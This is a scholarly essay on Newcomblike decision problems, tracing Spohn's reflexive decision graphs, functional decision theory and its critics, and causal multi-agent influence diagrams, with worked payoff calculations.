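The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorsed one-boxing without using a logical node. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he explains that he had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976 but had come to see the usual excuse, that the predictor rewards irrationality, as self-pitying and wrong. He still considers himself a causal decision theorist. He proposes distinguishing an action from the decision that causes it, and uses a decision node to represent the whole mental state of beliefs, desires and intention that leads to the action. A graph that includes such nodes is a reflexive decision graph.

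Spohn introduces the idea with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and what you do at noon doesn't affect the reward. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and if you foresee that, you can hardly form the intention. Spohn points out that the scientist has asked for a decision before midnight. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, so it is rational to decide to drink and then drink without reconsidering.

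He draws Newcomb's problem in the same way:

Action ← Decision → Prediction

Spohn thinks the decision itself is the common cause of the prediction and the action. Every arrow in his graph runs from an earlier cause to a later effect. If the decision produces the matching prediction 99% of the time, the agent does far better by deciding to one-box. Eells had drawn a different graph, in which some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes only the action. He argued that an agent who knows her own decision learns nothing more about the prediction from her action, so she should take both boxes. Spohn agrees that she should take both boxes in Eells's graph.

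An ordinary decision graph has no node for the decision, so Spohn has to explain what happens when one removes it. Removing a common cause leaves its two effects correlated, and his general rule is to connect them with an arrow from the earlier to the later. In Newcomb's problem, that arrow would run from the prediction to the action, and the next step, which cuts all arrows into actions, would delete it. Spohn therefore makes an exception. When the agent's current decision is the common cause, the new arrow always runs from the action to the other effect, even if the other effect came first:

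Action → Prediction → Money, Action → Money

This graph misrepresents Newcomb's problem if one reads all its arrows causally. Spohn calls the arrow to the prediction a "shadow arrow". It means that the action and the prediction share a cause, not that the action changes the past. He defends the exception by arguing that timing is irrelevant to the causal structure. If the arrow always followed time, the link to an effect would survive the cut if the effect came after the action, but not if it came before.

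One can test whether the exception is ad hoc by leaving the decision node in the graph and intervening there. Setting the decision to one-boxing makes a prediction of one-boxing 99% probable, as in the shortened graph. So the shadow arrow is just a notational shorthand for anyone who agrees that deliberating settles an agent's decision and doesn't directly move her hand.

Spohn's position also differs from EDT, because he counts a correlation in favour of an act only when the agent's own decision is the common cause. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, he advises smoking. If the desire to smoke itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he would advise against both smoking and having the desire.

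Spohn acknowledges that timing is the weak point. In the usual story, the agent learns about the boxes only after the predictor has made its forecast, so her decision seems to come too late to have caused it. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along, and that deliberating only reveals the commitment to her. He compares this commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held before anyone asked. The comparison makes unreflective commitments more plausible, but it doesn't show that everyone who faces the problem has one. If the agent was undecided when the predictor examined her, the arrow from decision to prediction doesn't belong in the graph, and Spohn's argument gives her no reason to take one box.

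### A physical node or a logical one

Commenters in 2014 noticed that Spohn's decision nodes closely resemble Yudkowsky's logical nodes. Both have arrows to the action and the prediction, and both lead to one-boxing. But Spohn's node stands for an event in someone's head at a particular time, whereas a logical node has no time or place. Suppose the predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., when he has never considered Newcomb's problem, and he forms no view on it until 8 a.m. Spohn would need to find a commitment already present in Andy at 7 a.m., while Yudkowsky needs only the fact that Andy and the copy carry out the same computation.

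The difference is greater for two programs that play a prisoner's dilemma on separate machines. Each has its own decision event, which does not cause the other program's act. Intervening on one program's decision node, as Spohn defines it, leaves the other's decision unchanged, so the program defects. The exception would be a program that chose its move before someone copied it, because that one decision would cause both acts. With a logical node, the programs cooperate whether they decided before or after the copying.

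However, Spohn's arrows are easier to test. A scientist could in principle change a person's intention with a drug and see whether the brain scanner's reading changed, but no experiment could change the output of a fixed computation while leaving the computation the same. A causal theorist therefore has to accept less to use Spohn's graph, but the graph covers fewer cases.

### Edges for correlation and constraint

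A proposal published online in 2014 tried to keep CDT and add "entanglement" between nodes. In one version, two agents are entangled over a pair of decisions if, given the same beliefs, they always act alike in each. The proposal assumed a graph that already had the right logical nodes, and a commenter asked where those nodes were supposed to come from. Without an answer, whoever draws the graph must solve the hardest part of the problem.

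One commenter suggested a more general method, in which the modeller would add two-way edges for correlation and a CDT agent would pass information about its choice along them. Another commenter, who worked on causal graphs, replied that such edges already exist, but that one has to define exactly what each kind means, and especially what it means to leave one out. Pearl's double-headed arrow stands for a hidden common cause. An undirected edge can stand for a feedback process that has settled into equilibrium. One can also define an edge for a deterministic constraint, such as two variables always having the same value. Dan Geiger had developed a way to read independencies from graphs with such constraints.

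The commenter compared two graphs that differ only in the middle edge:

A → B ↔ C ← D

A → B — C ← D

Knowing A can help you predict C in the graph with the undirected edge, because a change in B affects C, but it can't in the graph with the double-headed arrow. Suppose B and C are the two calculator screens and A is a loose wire in Mongolia. The wire may spoil the display in Mongolia, but knowing about it doesn't help you predict the display on Neptune, so the double-headed arrow describes this case better.

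A constraint that the screens must always match would fail for the same reason. If someone paints a 0 over the screen in Mongolia, the screen on Neptune doesn't change, and if someone shoves Andy's hand onto the wrong button, his copy's choice doesn't change either. A double-headed arrow would predict this correctly, but an edge that forced the two choices to match would not. However, an intervention on Andy's choice also cuts the double-headed arrow, so a CDT agent who used it would still take both boxes. A logical node can represent both the shove and the decision. The shove cuts only the arrow from the output to Andy's button press, while setting the output changes what both Andy and his copy do.

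## Intervening on the output of a decision procedure (2014 to 2021)

Yudkowsky argued that some graphs need a node for the output of a computation, but he left open how to build such a graph in general. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) worked on that problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They wanted an exact definition of the best available decision because they thought people would need one to build very capable AI systems that decide well. Comparing a deterministic program's options requires imagining it doing something it won't do, and they asked what else would be different if it did.

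### One node above both acts

Take two copies of one program that play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The graph of physical causes has no directed path from one act to the other:

Agent's act → Agent's payoff ← Opponent's act

Let *p* be the probability that the opponent cooperates. As before, an intervention on the agent's act leaves *p* unchanged, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p* and defecting has an expected payoff of 2*p* + 1. A CDT agent therefore defects whatever *p* is, its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

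Soares and Fallenstein add a node for the algorithm that both programs run:

Agent's act ← Algorithm's output → Opponent's act

Setting the output to "cooperate" changes both acts and gives the agent a payoff of 2, while setting it to "defect" gives the agent 1. The agent therefore cooperates, even though it cares only about its own payoff.

A causal theorist replies that this agent cannot affect the opponent's act, so defecting still earns one unit more. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, grants that twins who cooperate do better than twins who defect, but regards the dilemma as one of several situations in which an agent would be better off being irrational.

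Soares and Fallenstein accept the causal calculation for a programmer who can alter one copy after the copying and before the game. They say she should make it defect, because her change affects only that copy. They deny that a program reasoning about what to choose is in the same position, since the other machine is running the same reasoning.

### Partial copies

The opponent doesn't have to be an exact copy. Suppose it does what the agent does with probability *q* and the opposite otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein draw this with a random variable X, which determines whether the opponent matches or reverses the agent's choice:

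Agent's act ← Algorithm's output → Opponent's act ← X

Setting the output to "cooperate" gives 2 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2*q*. Setting it to "defect" gives 1 with probability *q* and 3 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3 − 2*q*. Cooperating is better when *q* is above 0.75.

| Probability of a match | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
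| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The threshold matches the one Lewis's formula gave for these payoffs, because in this graph intervening on the output has the same effect as conditioning on the act.

However, the match rate alone doesn't determine what the agent should do. Suppose the opponent's program is unrelated to the agent's and defects 80% of the time. It will match an agent that always defects in 80% of games, as the partial copy would. But no arrow runs from the algorithm's output to this opponent's act, so cooperating is worth 0.4 and defecting 1.4. The modeller can't distinguish the two opponents from records of their games against an agent that always defects, and so has to know why the acts match.

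### Before and after the copying

Soares and Fallenstein's main argument against the causal theorist is that a CDT agent would choose differently before being copied than after. Suppose a program can rewrite itself at two times, once before someone copies it and once afterwards, when both copies are waiting to play. Before the copying, a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent's payoff will rise from 1 to 2. If it misses that chance, it doesn't rewrite itself later, because the other copy is by then a separate machine whose choice it treats as independent of its own. Yet its preferences are the same at both times, and the two copies are still certain to choose alike.

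A causal theorist can answer that the agent's powers have changed even though its preferences haven't, since the early rewrite causes two acts and the late one causes only one. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that rational advice can change over time in this way.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that this answer matters in practice because an agent can't repair itself once, early on, and then do well for good. A CDT agent would rewrite itself to respect correlations that arise from its present choice, but not those that began before that choice. In their example, a researcher has obtained a wealthy program's original source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. She can release a virus that will cost her and the program $150 million each unless the program pays her $100 million. She'll release it only if she is confident of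 payment. The program knows all this. After she has taken the code but before she decides, it can rewrite itself to refuse to pay.

The program would benefit from rewriting itself, because the researcher could predict the rewrite from the original code. But a CDT agent treats her prediction as causally independent of anything it does now. If it is sure that she has predicted no rewrite, it expects the virus to arrive whether or not it rewrites itself. Rewriting would then raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so the agent would pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

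### Difficulties with drawing the nodes

Soares and Fallenstein also object to the graph that CDT requires. It has one node for the agent's act, but an accurate physical description of a program contains only transistors and their states. Someone has to decide which of these count as the act, which may be hard if the program runs on several machines at once. Combining them into one node can also omit relevant effects. Some choices take more computation than others and may overheat the hardware, so the effects of a choice can depend on how the program reaches it. A modeller who foresees this can add a node for heat. Soares and Fallenstein accept a single act node as a practical shortcut, but they doubt that it lets a CDT agent identify the best act in every case.

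They acknowledge that their own graph has the same problem and others. It needs a node for the algorithm, separate from the physical processes that carry it out. Two machines may run the same algorithm in different programming languages, or someone may have disguised the code of one of them, so the match can be hard to detect. Even a perfect detector of copies wouldn't produce the graph for the 80% opponent, which isn't a copy.

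Algorithms that correlate without referring to each other are harder still. For example, a rival may base its decisions on a rough model of the agent's usual behavior. Setting the agent's output should perhaps change the rival's decision, but Soares and Fallenstein had no general rule for when or by how much.

They therefore turned to an agent that searches for a proof that a certain outcome follows if its algorithm selects a certain policy, so nobody has to locate the copies by hand. But if a program provably will not choose an option, any claim about what would follow from choosing it is also trivially provable, so the search can rank that option as the best.

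### Three formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to graphs in 2017 with a theory they called functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would have the best consequences. Their formula follows the pattern of the earlier ones for EDT and CDT. P now stands for the agent's probabilities, G for its graph, and argmax for the act *a* that makes the expression after it largest:

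EDT(P, o) = argmaxₐ E[U | O = o, A = a]

CDT(P, G, o) = argmaxₐ E[U | do(A = a), O = o]

FDT(P, G, o) = argmaxₐ E[U | do("FDT(P, G, o)" = a)]

The quotation marks in the third formula indicate a variable in the agent's model that stands for the result of the calculation the agent is carrying out. The agent can model its own calculation without circularity because a program can contain an exact description of itself without having computed its output. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to construct such programs.

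All three formulas select the same act if the act causes all of its correlations with other variables, apart from its dependence on the procedure's output. This is true for the student deciding whether to study for her exam. The formulas can select different acts when the act also correlates with something it doesn't cause. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent calculates the same values as an EDT agent and takes one box.

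In the smoking lesion problem, the agent smokes, as a CDT agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion makes people enjoy smoking, so people with and without it have different utility functions and run the procedure on different inputs. The graph therefore has two output nodes, and the lesion determines which one controls the act. Setting either output doesn't change the probability of the lesion. The agent can't tell which utility function she has. If she has the lesion with probability *p*, and smoking is worth $1,000 to people who have it, then outputting "smoke" is better by *p* × $1,000.

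FDT also differs from CDT in how an agent responds to evidence. A CDT agent conditions on what she has observed, while an FDT agent uses the observation only to select the node on which she intervenes. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. The predictor puts the million in the large box if and only if it expects the agent to leave the thousand on seeing the large box full. An EDT or CDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000.

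An FDT agent has separate nodes for her output on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one. She is looking at a full box, so she intervenes on the first. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and she would take both boxes if the large one were empty:

- Leave the thousand: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The calculation does not take it as given that the box is full, so she leaves the thousand even though she can see that taking it would make her richer.

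### Keeping some correlations and dropping others

An example from Soares and Fallenstein shows how this differs from conditioning. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. She sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The letter explains this rule.

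An EDT agent that receives the letter reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, and so a loss of $100 million, while refusing would mean a loss of $150 million. It pays. Self-knowledge is no help here, unlike in Eells's defence of EDT, because the correlation comes from the letter and not from any hidden craving. Scandal and prediction are both causes of the letter, so they become correlated for an agent that has received it:

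Scandal → Letter ← Prediction ← Procedure's output → Payment

In this graph, an intervention on the output changes whether the letter arrives but not whether there is a scandal. If the output is "pay", the expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars. If it is "refuse", the expected loss is 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million dollars. An FDT agent therefore refuses. A CDT agent also refuses, because by its reckoning paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

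Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT does worst in a problem they adapt from Gibbard and Harper. Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and survival is worth $1,000,000 to her. An FDT agent expects Death in whichever city she chooses, so she stays and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so the more she expects to choose one city, the better the other looks.

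Suppose someone then offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Using it would give her a real 50% chance of survival, and without it she is certain to die. But whatever probability she assigns to Death being in Damascus, one of the two cities seems to offer her at least a 50% chance already, so she turns the coin down. This seems a stronger objection to CDT than the twin dilemma, because she can be certain that she will die without the coin and still put no value on it. Schwarz writes that most causal theorists would deny that CDT goes wrong in a similar published case.

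### Which odds should count

Schwarz's own objection to FDT involves a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people but can make mistakes. She threatens to ruin you unless you pay her $1 once. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz finds this insane, because you have already received the threat and can no longer avoid it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a payment of $1,000 and a possible loss of $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability *e*, refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent refuses whenever *e* is below 0.1%, even after she receives the letter.

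The philosopher William MacAskill gave a more extreme example as one of several objections in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You have to take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she expected you to take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she wrote that she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice cannot affect anyone's future behaviour.

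An FDT agent takes the left box, despite the bomb in it. If her procedure's output on this input were "left", the simulation would almost certainly have output "left" too, and there would be no bomb. She therefore compares a certain loss of $100 with a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning, and would take the right box only if burning were worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement on any decision theory, that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should take the better one.

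Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that one should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent sees anything. On this view, someone who sees the bomb and complains about FDT is like a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and concludes that it was a bad bet. Other commenters noted that MacAskill's requirement would also forbid keeping a promise to pay a driver who has already rescued you from the desert, even if she rescued you only because she foresaw that you would pay.

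Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill hadn't said what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, an agent who sees one knows that the predictor has made a mistake. The commenter thought that in that case updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009, would also recommend the right-hand box. If the simulation sees a bomb too, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. She might then take the bomb to help the real person, but only if she cares about that person.

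Demski's reply shows that an FDT agent pursues a coherent goal, but it gives no reason for someone who can already see the bomb to count the cases in which there wasn't one. MacAskill suggests that one can keep CDT and apply it to dispositions as well as acts, much as some two-boxers would cultivate a disposition to one-box. Demski answers that one can apply the same method to a procedure's output on a particular input, and that this leads back to FDT's advice.

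Schwarz instead proposes changing what the agent wants. In his version of the twin dilemma, both prisoners serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If each cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own, each wants to minimize their total, which is two years when both stay silent and ten otherwise. Staying silent is then never worse than confessing, so a CDT agent can choose it without an algorithm node. This works for the prisoners, but Schwarz says it wouldn't make a CDT agent take one box in Newcomb's problem.

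Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT agents live worse lives. Someone believes that having children would make him miserable, that his father faced exactly the same choice, and that his father followed FDT. If the procedure's output were "no children", he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So he has children and is miserable. A reader replied that the father can have faced exactly the same choice only if the grandfather had too, and so on back through every generation. The first ancestor in the line would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he meant a version in which the father's choice is only probably the same. The reader's point still seems to count against the version in which the choices are identical, because a father who had no such belief about his own father would have given the procedure a different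 input.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

All these calculations set a procedure's output to values it doesn't have. If a function outputs "cooperate" on a certain input, it does so by logical necessity. Supposing it outputs "defect" is like supposing a correct sum has a different answer. An FDT agent has to make this kind of supposition for every option except the one she ends up taking.

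Yudkowsky and Soares considered avoiding the problem by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a *different* function. But the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. For the prediction to match her act, she would have to imagine that everyone who models her real function gets the new function's answer. She would then again be supposing something false about what the real function outputs.

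Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were true and what would follow if it were false, although one of the two is presumably impossible. The comparison helps more with an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do than with one who already knows, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem to be almost certain that she will take one box.

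Schwarz raises three problems. First, mathematicians who suppose something false for the sake of a proof accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if the procedure were to output "take both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million. Second, an agent who supposes a false output while remaining certain of basic arithmetic has incoherent probabilities, because arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. Third, if the function gave a different output in this problem, it might do so in others as well, because a supposition about a function isn't limited to one time and place. An agent who allowed for that might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

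Demski's answer to the second problem was logical induction, a method that assigns something like probabilities to mathematical statements without requiring certainty about everything that known facts imply. He added that so far it had yielded only a way of conditioning on an output, which is closer to EDT than to FDT.

The graph prevents the first problem. An intervention changes one node and updates only the nodes downstream of it, without deriving every theorem that would follow, so a contradiction can't spread to a node that no arrow reaches. But whoever draws the arrows has to know in advance what a false output would and wouldn't change, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no way to find this out. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the arrows that FDT needs, and Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure that Pearl's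 framework allows it. They assume the agent is given the graph, and describe the missing method as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Demski thought the theories differ less than they seem to, since CDT also takes its graph as given. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls both players than that they run on separate computers. He conceded that if a robot learned the arrows representing this control with ordinary causal methods, it might get them by accident, with no principle to justify them.

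Another defence is that causal theorists face the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent imagines her act changing while the output of her decision function stays the same, which is like imagining that a working calculator shows the wrong answer. Schwarz denies this. When he considers what would happen if you took one box, he imagines that your decision function outputs one-boxing and that a fallible predictor was wrong, which is possible. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a forum post, adds that a CDT agent need not hold fixed the initial conditions that determine her act.

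With two exact copies, the causal theorist needs a further supposition, because one function can't give two outputs on the same input. She can suppose that one machine malfunctions, or that the programs differ after all. Both suppositions contradict what the agent knows about the case, but not mathematics. Demski had also argued that physics is mathematics, so any change to a physical fact is a change to a mathematical one. He withdrew the argument after a commenter pointed out that one can define a physical system mathematically and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed.

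Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem, which is an ordinary claim about herself. This would avoid the contradiction, but the modeller would still have to decide whether a twin or a predictor's model changes along with her, which depends on whether it runs the same procedure as she does.

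### Whether two systems compute the same function

MacAskill thinks there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the foreign sign means "negative", the second calculator works out each sum and then flips its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If it means "positive", they run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is right. Likewise, MacAskill argues, whether a predictor's simulation runs an FDT agent's algorithm depends on how one chooses to read the simulation's output. She should take one box on one reading and both on another.

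One commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each output of the first translates into an output of the second. A simulation that outputs "une boîte" is as useful to a predictor as one that outputs "one box". The decision problem determines which translation matters, because the predictor fills the opaque box after one output and leaves it empty after the other. I think this fully answers the calculator example, because whether an output leads to a million dollars, unlike the sign on the screen, is not a matter of convention.

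The payoffs can show how to read a predictor's output but not which other systems belong under the output node, so they don't resolve MacAskill's broader worry. On most accounts of physical computation, a system computes something if one can map its states onto the steps of the computation, and with enough freedom one can find such a mapping for almost anything. Some process in the American economy might happen to match the agent's procedure. An intervention on the output node would then change the economy too, and the agent would have to weigh effects that plainly have nothing to do with her choice.

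Demski called this a big challenge. He agreed that a satisfactory account must not have that consequence, and made two points in reply. First, people who think that minds are computations already need facts about which computation a brain is running, for instance to say whether an animal is suffering. Second, if reasonable people can assign different probabilities, perhaps they can also draw different arrows from an output node. The first point gives people who hold that view of minds a reason to expect an answer, but doesn't supply one. The second would make FDT usable, but two agents with the same evidence could then draw different arrows and reach opposite decisions, with nothing to show that either had made a mistake.

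Predictors that don't run the agent's procedure create a related difficulty. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor can do better than chance, which is enough for a Newcomb problem, but the forecast doesn't seem to depend on the output of anyone's procedure, so an FDT agent would take both boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor works. Several commenters accepted the advice and denied that it was a problem, since an English player can't become richer by taking only one box if the predictor rewards people for being Scottish.

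That reply seems right, but it narrows what FDT can claim, because an agent who knows only that a predictor has a good record doesn't yet know what to do. Demski suggested there could be intermediate cases. If a fairy tale that some Scots hear as children influences how they choose, then a different output from one Scot's procedure might go with different choices by some of the others, and so slightly change the pattern the predictor relies on.

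MacAskill also objects that FDT must draw a sharp line where none exists. In a series of processes running from a lesion to a full simulation of the agent, each slightly more like a predictor than the last, FDT's advice must switch at some point from taking two boxes to taking one. Commenters answered that any rule for picking the best option has such jumps. If the price of one hotel gradually rises, for example, a traveller eventually switches to another. But the two hotels are almost equally good at that point, whereas if an arrow from output to prediction is either present or absent, the advantage of one-boxing with a 99% predictor jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000 in a single step.

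The leap disappears if the agent is uncertain whether the prediction depends on her output. Suppose she gives probability *r* to the hypothesis that it does, and thinks that otherwise her output has no effect on the prediction. One-boxing then has an advantage of *r* × $980,000 − $1,000, which rises smoothly with *r* and passes zero when *r* is about 0.001. She should therefore take one box even if she only slightly suspects that the predictor models her procedure. This works only if there is a fact about whether the prediction depends on her output, and there may be no such fact if MacAskill is right about the calculators.

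## Causal graphs with several decision-makers (2021 to 2025)

Most of the graphs so far contain only one decision-maker. Predictors, opponents and second copies appear as chance nodes, and the modeller specifies how they behave. Game theorists instead treat every player as making a choice, so their graphs give each player a decision node. Two players' acts can be perfectly correlated in such a graph without either causing the other, but the correlation has to come from something the players observe. This leaves out the correlation between copies of a program, which Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to represent with a node for a procedure's output.

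### A decision node for each agent

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams in 2003 as an efficient way to represent and solve games. Each agent has her own decision nodes and utility nodes, and the arrows into a decision node still show what the agent knows when she decides.

Koller and Milch didn't require the other arrows to be causal. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) added this requirement in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. They define a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes a causal graph whatever decision rules the agents adopt. Once those rules are fixed, the truncated factorisation gives the result of any intervention.

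The agents' rules complete the joint distribution. If π_D is the decision rule at node D, then

Pr(all variables) = ∏ Pr(v | parents of V) × ∏ π_D(d | parents of D)

where V runs over the chance and utility nodes and D over the decision nodes. Each decision node contributes its own factor, and each agent picks her rules separately. A Nash equilibrium is a set of rules in which no agent could raise her own expected utility by changing only her own rules.

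### A coin that both players see

Suppose two players each press left or right and cannot communicate. Each gets 1 if they press the same side and 0 if they don't. Both can see a fair coin:

Act 1 ← Coin → Act 2

If both press left on heads and right on tails, they always match. This is an equilibrium because a player who broke the rule would miss a match.

| What happens to player 1's act | Probability that player 2 presses left | Player 1's expected payoff |
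|---|---|---|
| An observer learns that she pressed left | 1 | 1 |
| Someone makes her press left | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An observer who hasn't seen the coin can infer from a left press that it landed heads. But forcing player 1 to press left doesn't change how the coin landed, so player 2 still presses whichever side the coin indicates.

*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives an example with the same pattern. A defender whose forces are equally likely to be strong or weak sends an adversary either an explicit threat or a vague one. In one equilibrium, the defender makes an explicit threat only when its forces are strong, and the adversary attacks only when those forces are weak, whatever the message. The defender's payoff is 1 when the adversary does not attack strong forces and −1 when it attacks weak ones. Given an explicit threat, the defender's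 expected payoff is therefore 1. If allies force the defender to send an explicit threat regardless of its strength, the expected payoff is 0.

These differences don't make the players' own decisions Newcomblike. Player 1 sees the coin before she presses, so if it shows heads, she already knows that player 2 will press left, and her own act gives her no further evidence about that. In any causal game, the only parents of an agent's act are her observations. Given those observations, the causal Markov condition makes the act independent of everything it doesn't cause. Conditioning and intervening therefore give the same expected utility for any act that her rule might produce. Eells's tickle defence relied on the same fact, with a craving in place of the coin.

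### Correlated equilibrium

The coin is a simple case of what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. A chance device draws a combination of acts from a distribution that everyone knows, and each player learns only her own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from her part while the others follow theirs. Players who see a public coin know what the other will do, but private signals can leave them partly uncertain.

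A simpler deterrence game from Vonk and colleagues can illustrate private signals. The defender decides whether to carry out a threat of retaliation while the adversary decides whether to attack. The defender's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Attack | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Bluff | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes other than the disaster, with equal probability. An adversary told to hold back thinks the defender is equally likely to retaliate or bluff. Holding back is worth −0.5 to him and attacking is worth −499.5, so he obeys. If he is told to attack, he knows that the defender is bluffing, so attacking gets him 1 and holding back gets him 0. The same reasoning applies to the defender. Each side takes its aggressive option a third of the time, but never together. If they chose independently at the same rates,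 disaster would occur one time in nine.

A modeller can draw the device and the signals as chance nodes. The correlated equilibrium is then an ordinary equilibrium of the larger graph, where each player separately chooses a rule for responding to her signal.

A single agent may also want to correlate her own decisions. Suppose she presses left or right twice, but forgets her first press before making the second. She wins if the two presses match and an opponent fails to guess which side she chose. If she randomises separately at each press, the opponent can limit her chance of winning to a quarter. If she instead tosses a coin once at the start to choose a plan, either two lefts or two rights, she wins half the time. Hammond and colleagues call a probability distribution over whole plans a mixed policy.

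With separate randomisation, this game has no Nash equilibrium. Whatever the opponent does, the player could win at least half the time by choosing left twice or right twice, but whatever rules she uses, the opponent can limit her to winning a quarter of the time. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) deals with such cases by allowing mixed policies and two types of correlated equilibrium.

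### Why the copies drop out

Two copies of a program on separate machines see no coin and receive no signal. Someone who knows that the programs are identical but hasn't run them might give a probability of one half to both cooperating and one half to both defecting. No pair of separately chosen rules produces that distribution. If each player independently cooperates half the time, they match only half the time. If both are certain to cooperate, they always match, but then an observer learns nothing new about one player from seeing what the other does.

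Hammond and colleagues mention that one could put a probability distribution over the agents' rules, which would represent the observer's uncertainty about the copies. This wouldn't change the advice to either copy, because in a Nash equilibrium each player's rule must be a best reply to the other's rule, held fixed. In the twin dilemma, defecting is the best reply whichever rule the other copy follows, so both copies defect.

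Game theory can tie two decisions to one rule by modelling an absent-minded agent, a case that Fox and colleagues also treat. Such an agent cannot tell which of several decisions she is facing, so she must use the same rule for all of them. A modeller could draw the two copies as a single absent-minded agent with two decision nodes. If this agent cooperates with probability *x* at each node, the payoffs used earlier give each copy 1 + *x* on average, so she should always cooperate. But this treats the copies as one agent making one choice, which a causal decision theorist would deny they are.

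### Mechanism nodes

An agent's choice of decision rule depends on the rest of the game. Hammond and colleagues represent this dependence by giving each node an extra parent, called a mechanism node. This parent holds the agent's decision rule for a decision node, the probability table for a chance node, and the payoff table for a utility node. Philip Dawid had drawn such parents before, but hadn't examined how they depend on one another.

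The main example is a hiring game based on a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree but not whether the worker is lazy:

Temperament → Degree → Job offer

A job raises the worker's payoff by 5. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one.

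Hammond and colleagues draw arrows between mechanism nodes to show what each agent needs to know to find her best rule. Arrows run both ways between the worker's rule and the firm's. The worker's best rule depends on whom the firm hires, and the firm's depends on which workers go to university, because that determines what a degree reveals about temperament. An arrow runs from the firm's payoffs to the firm's rule but not to the worker's, because a worker who knows whom the firm will hire doesn't need to know why.

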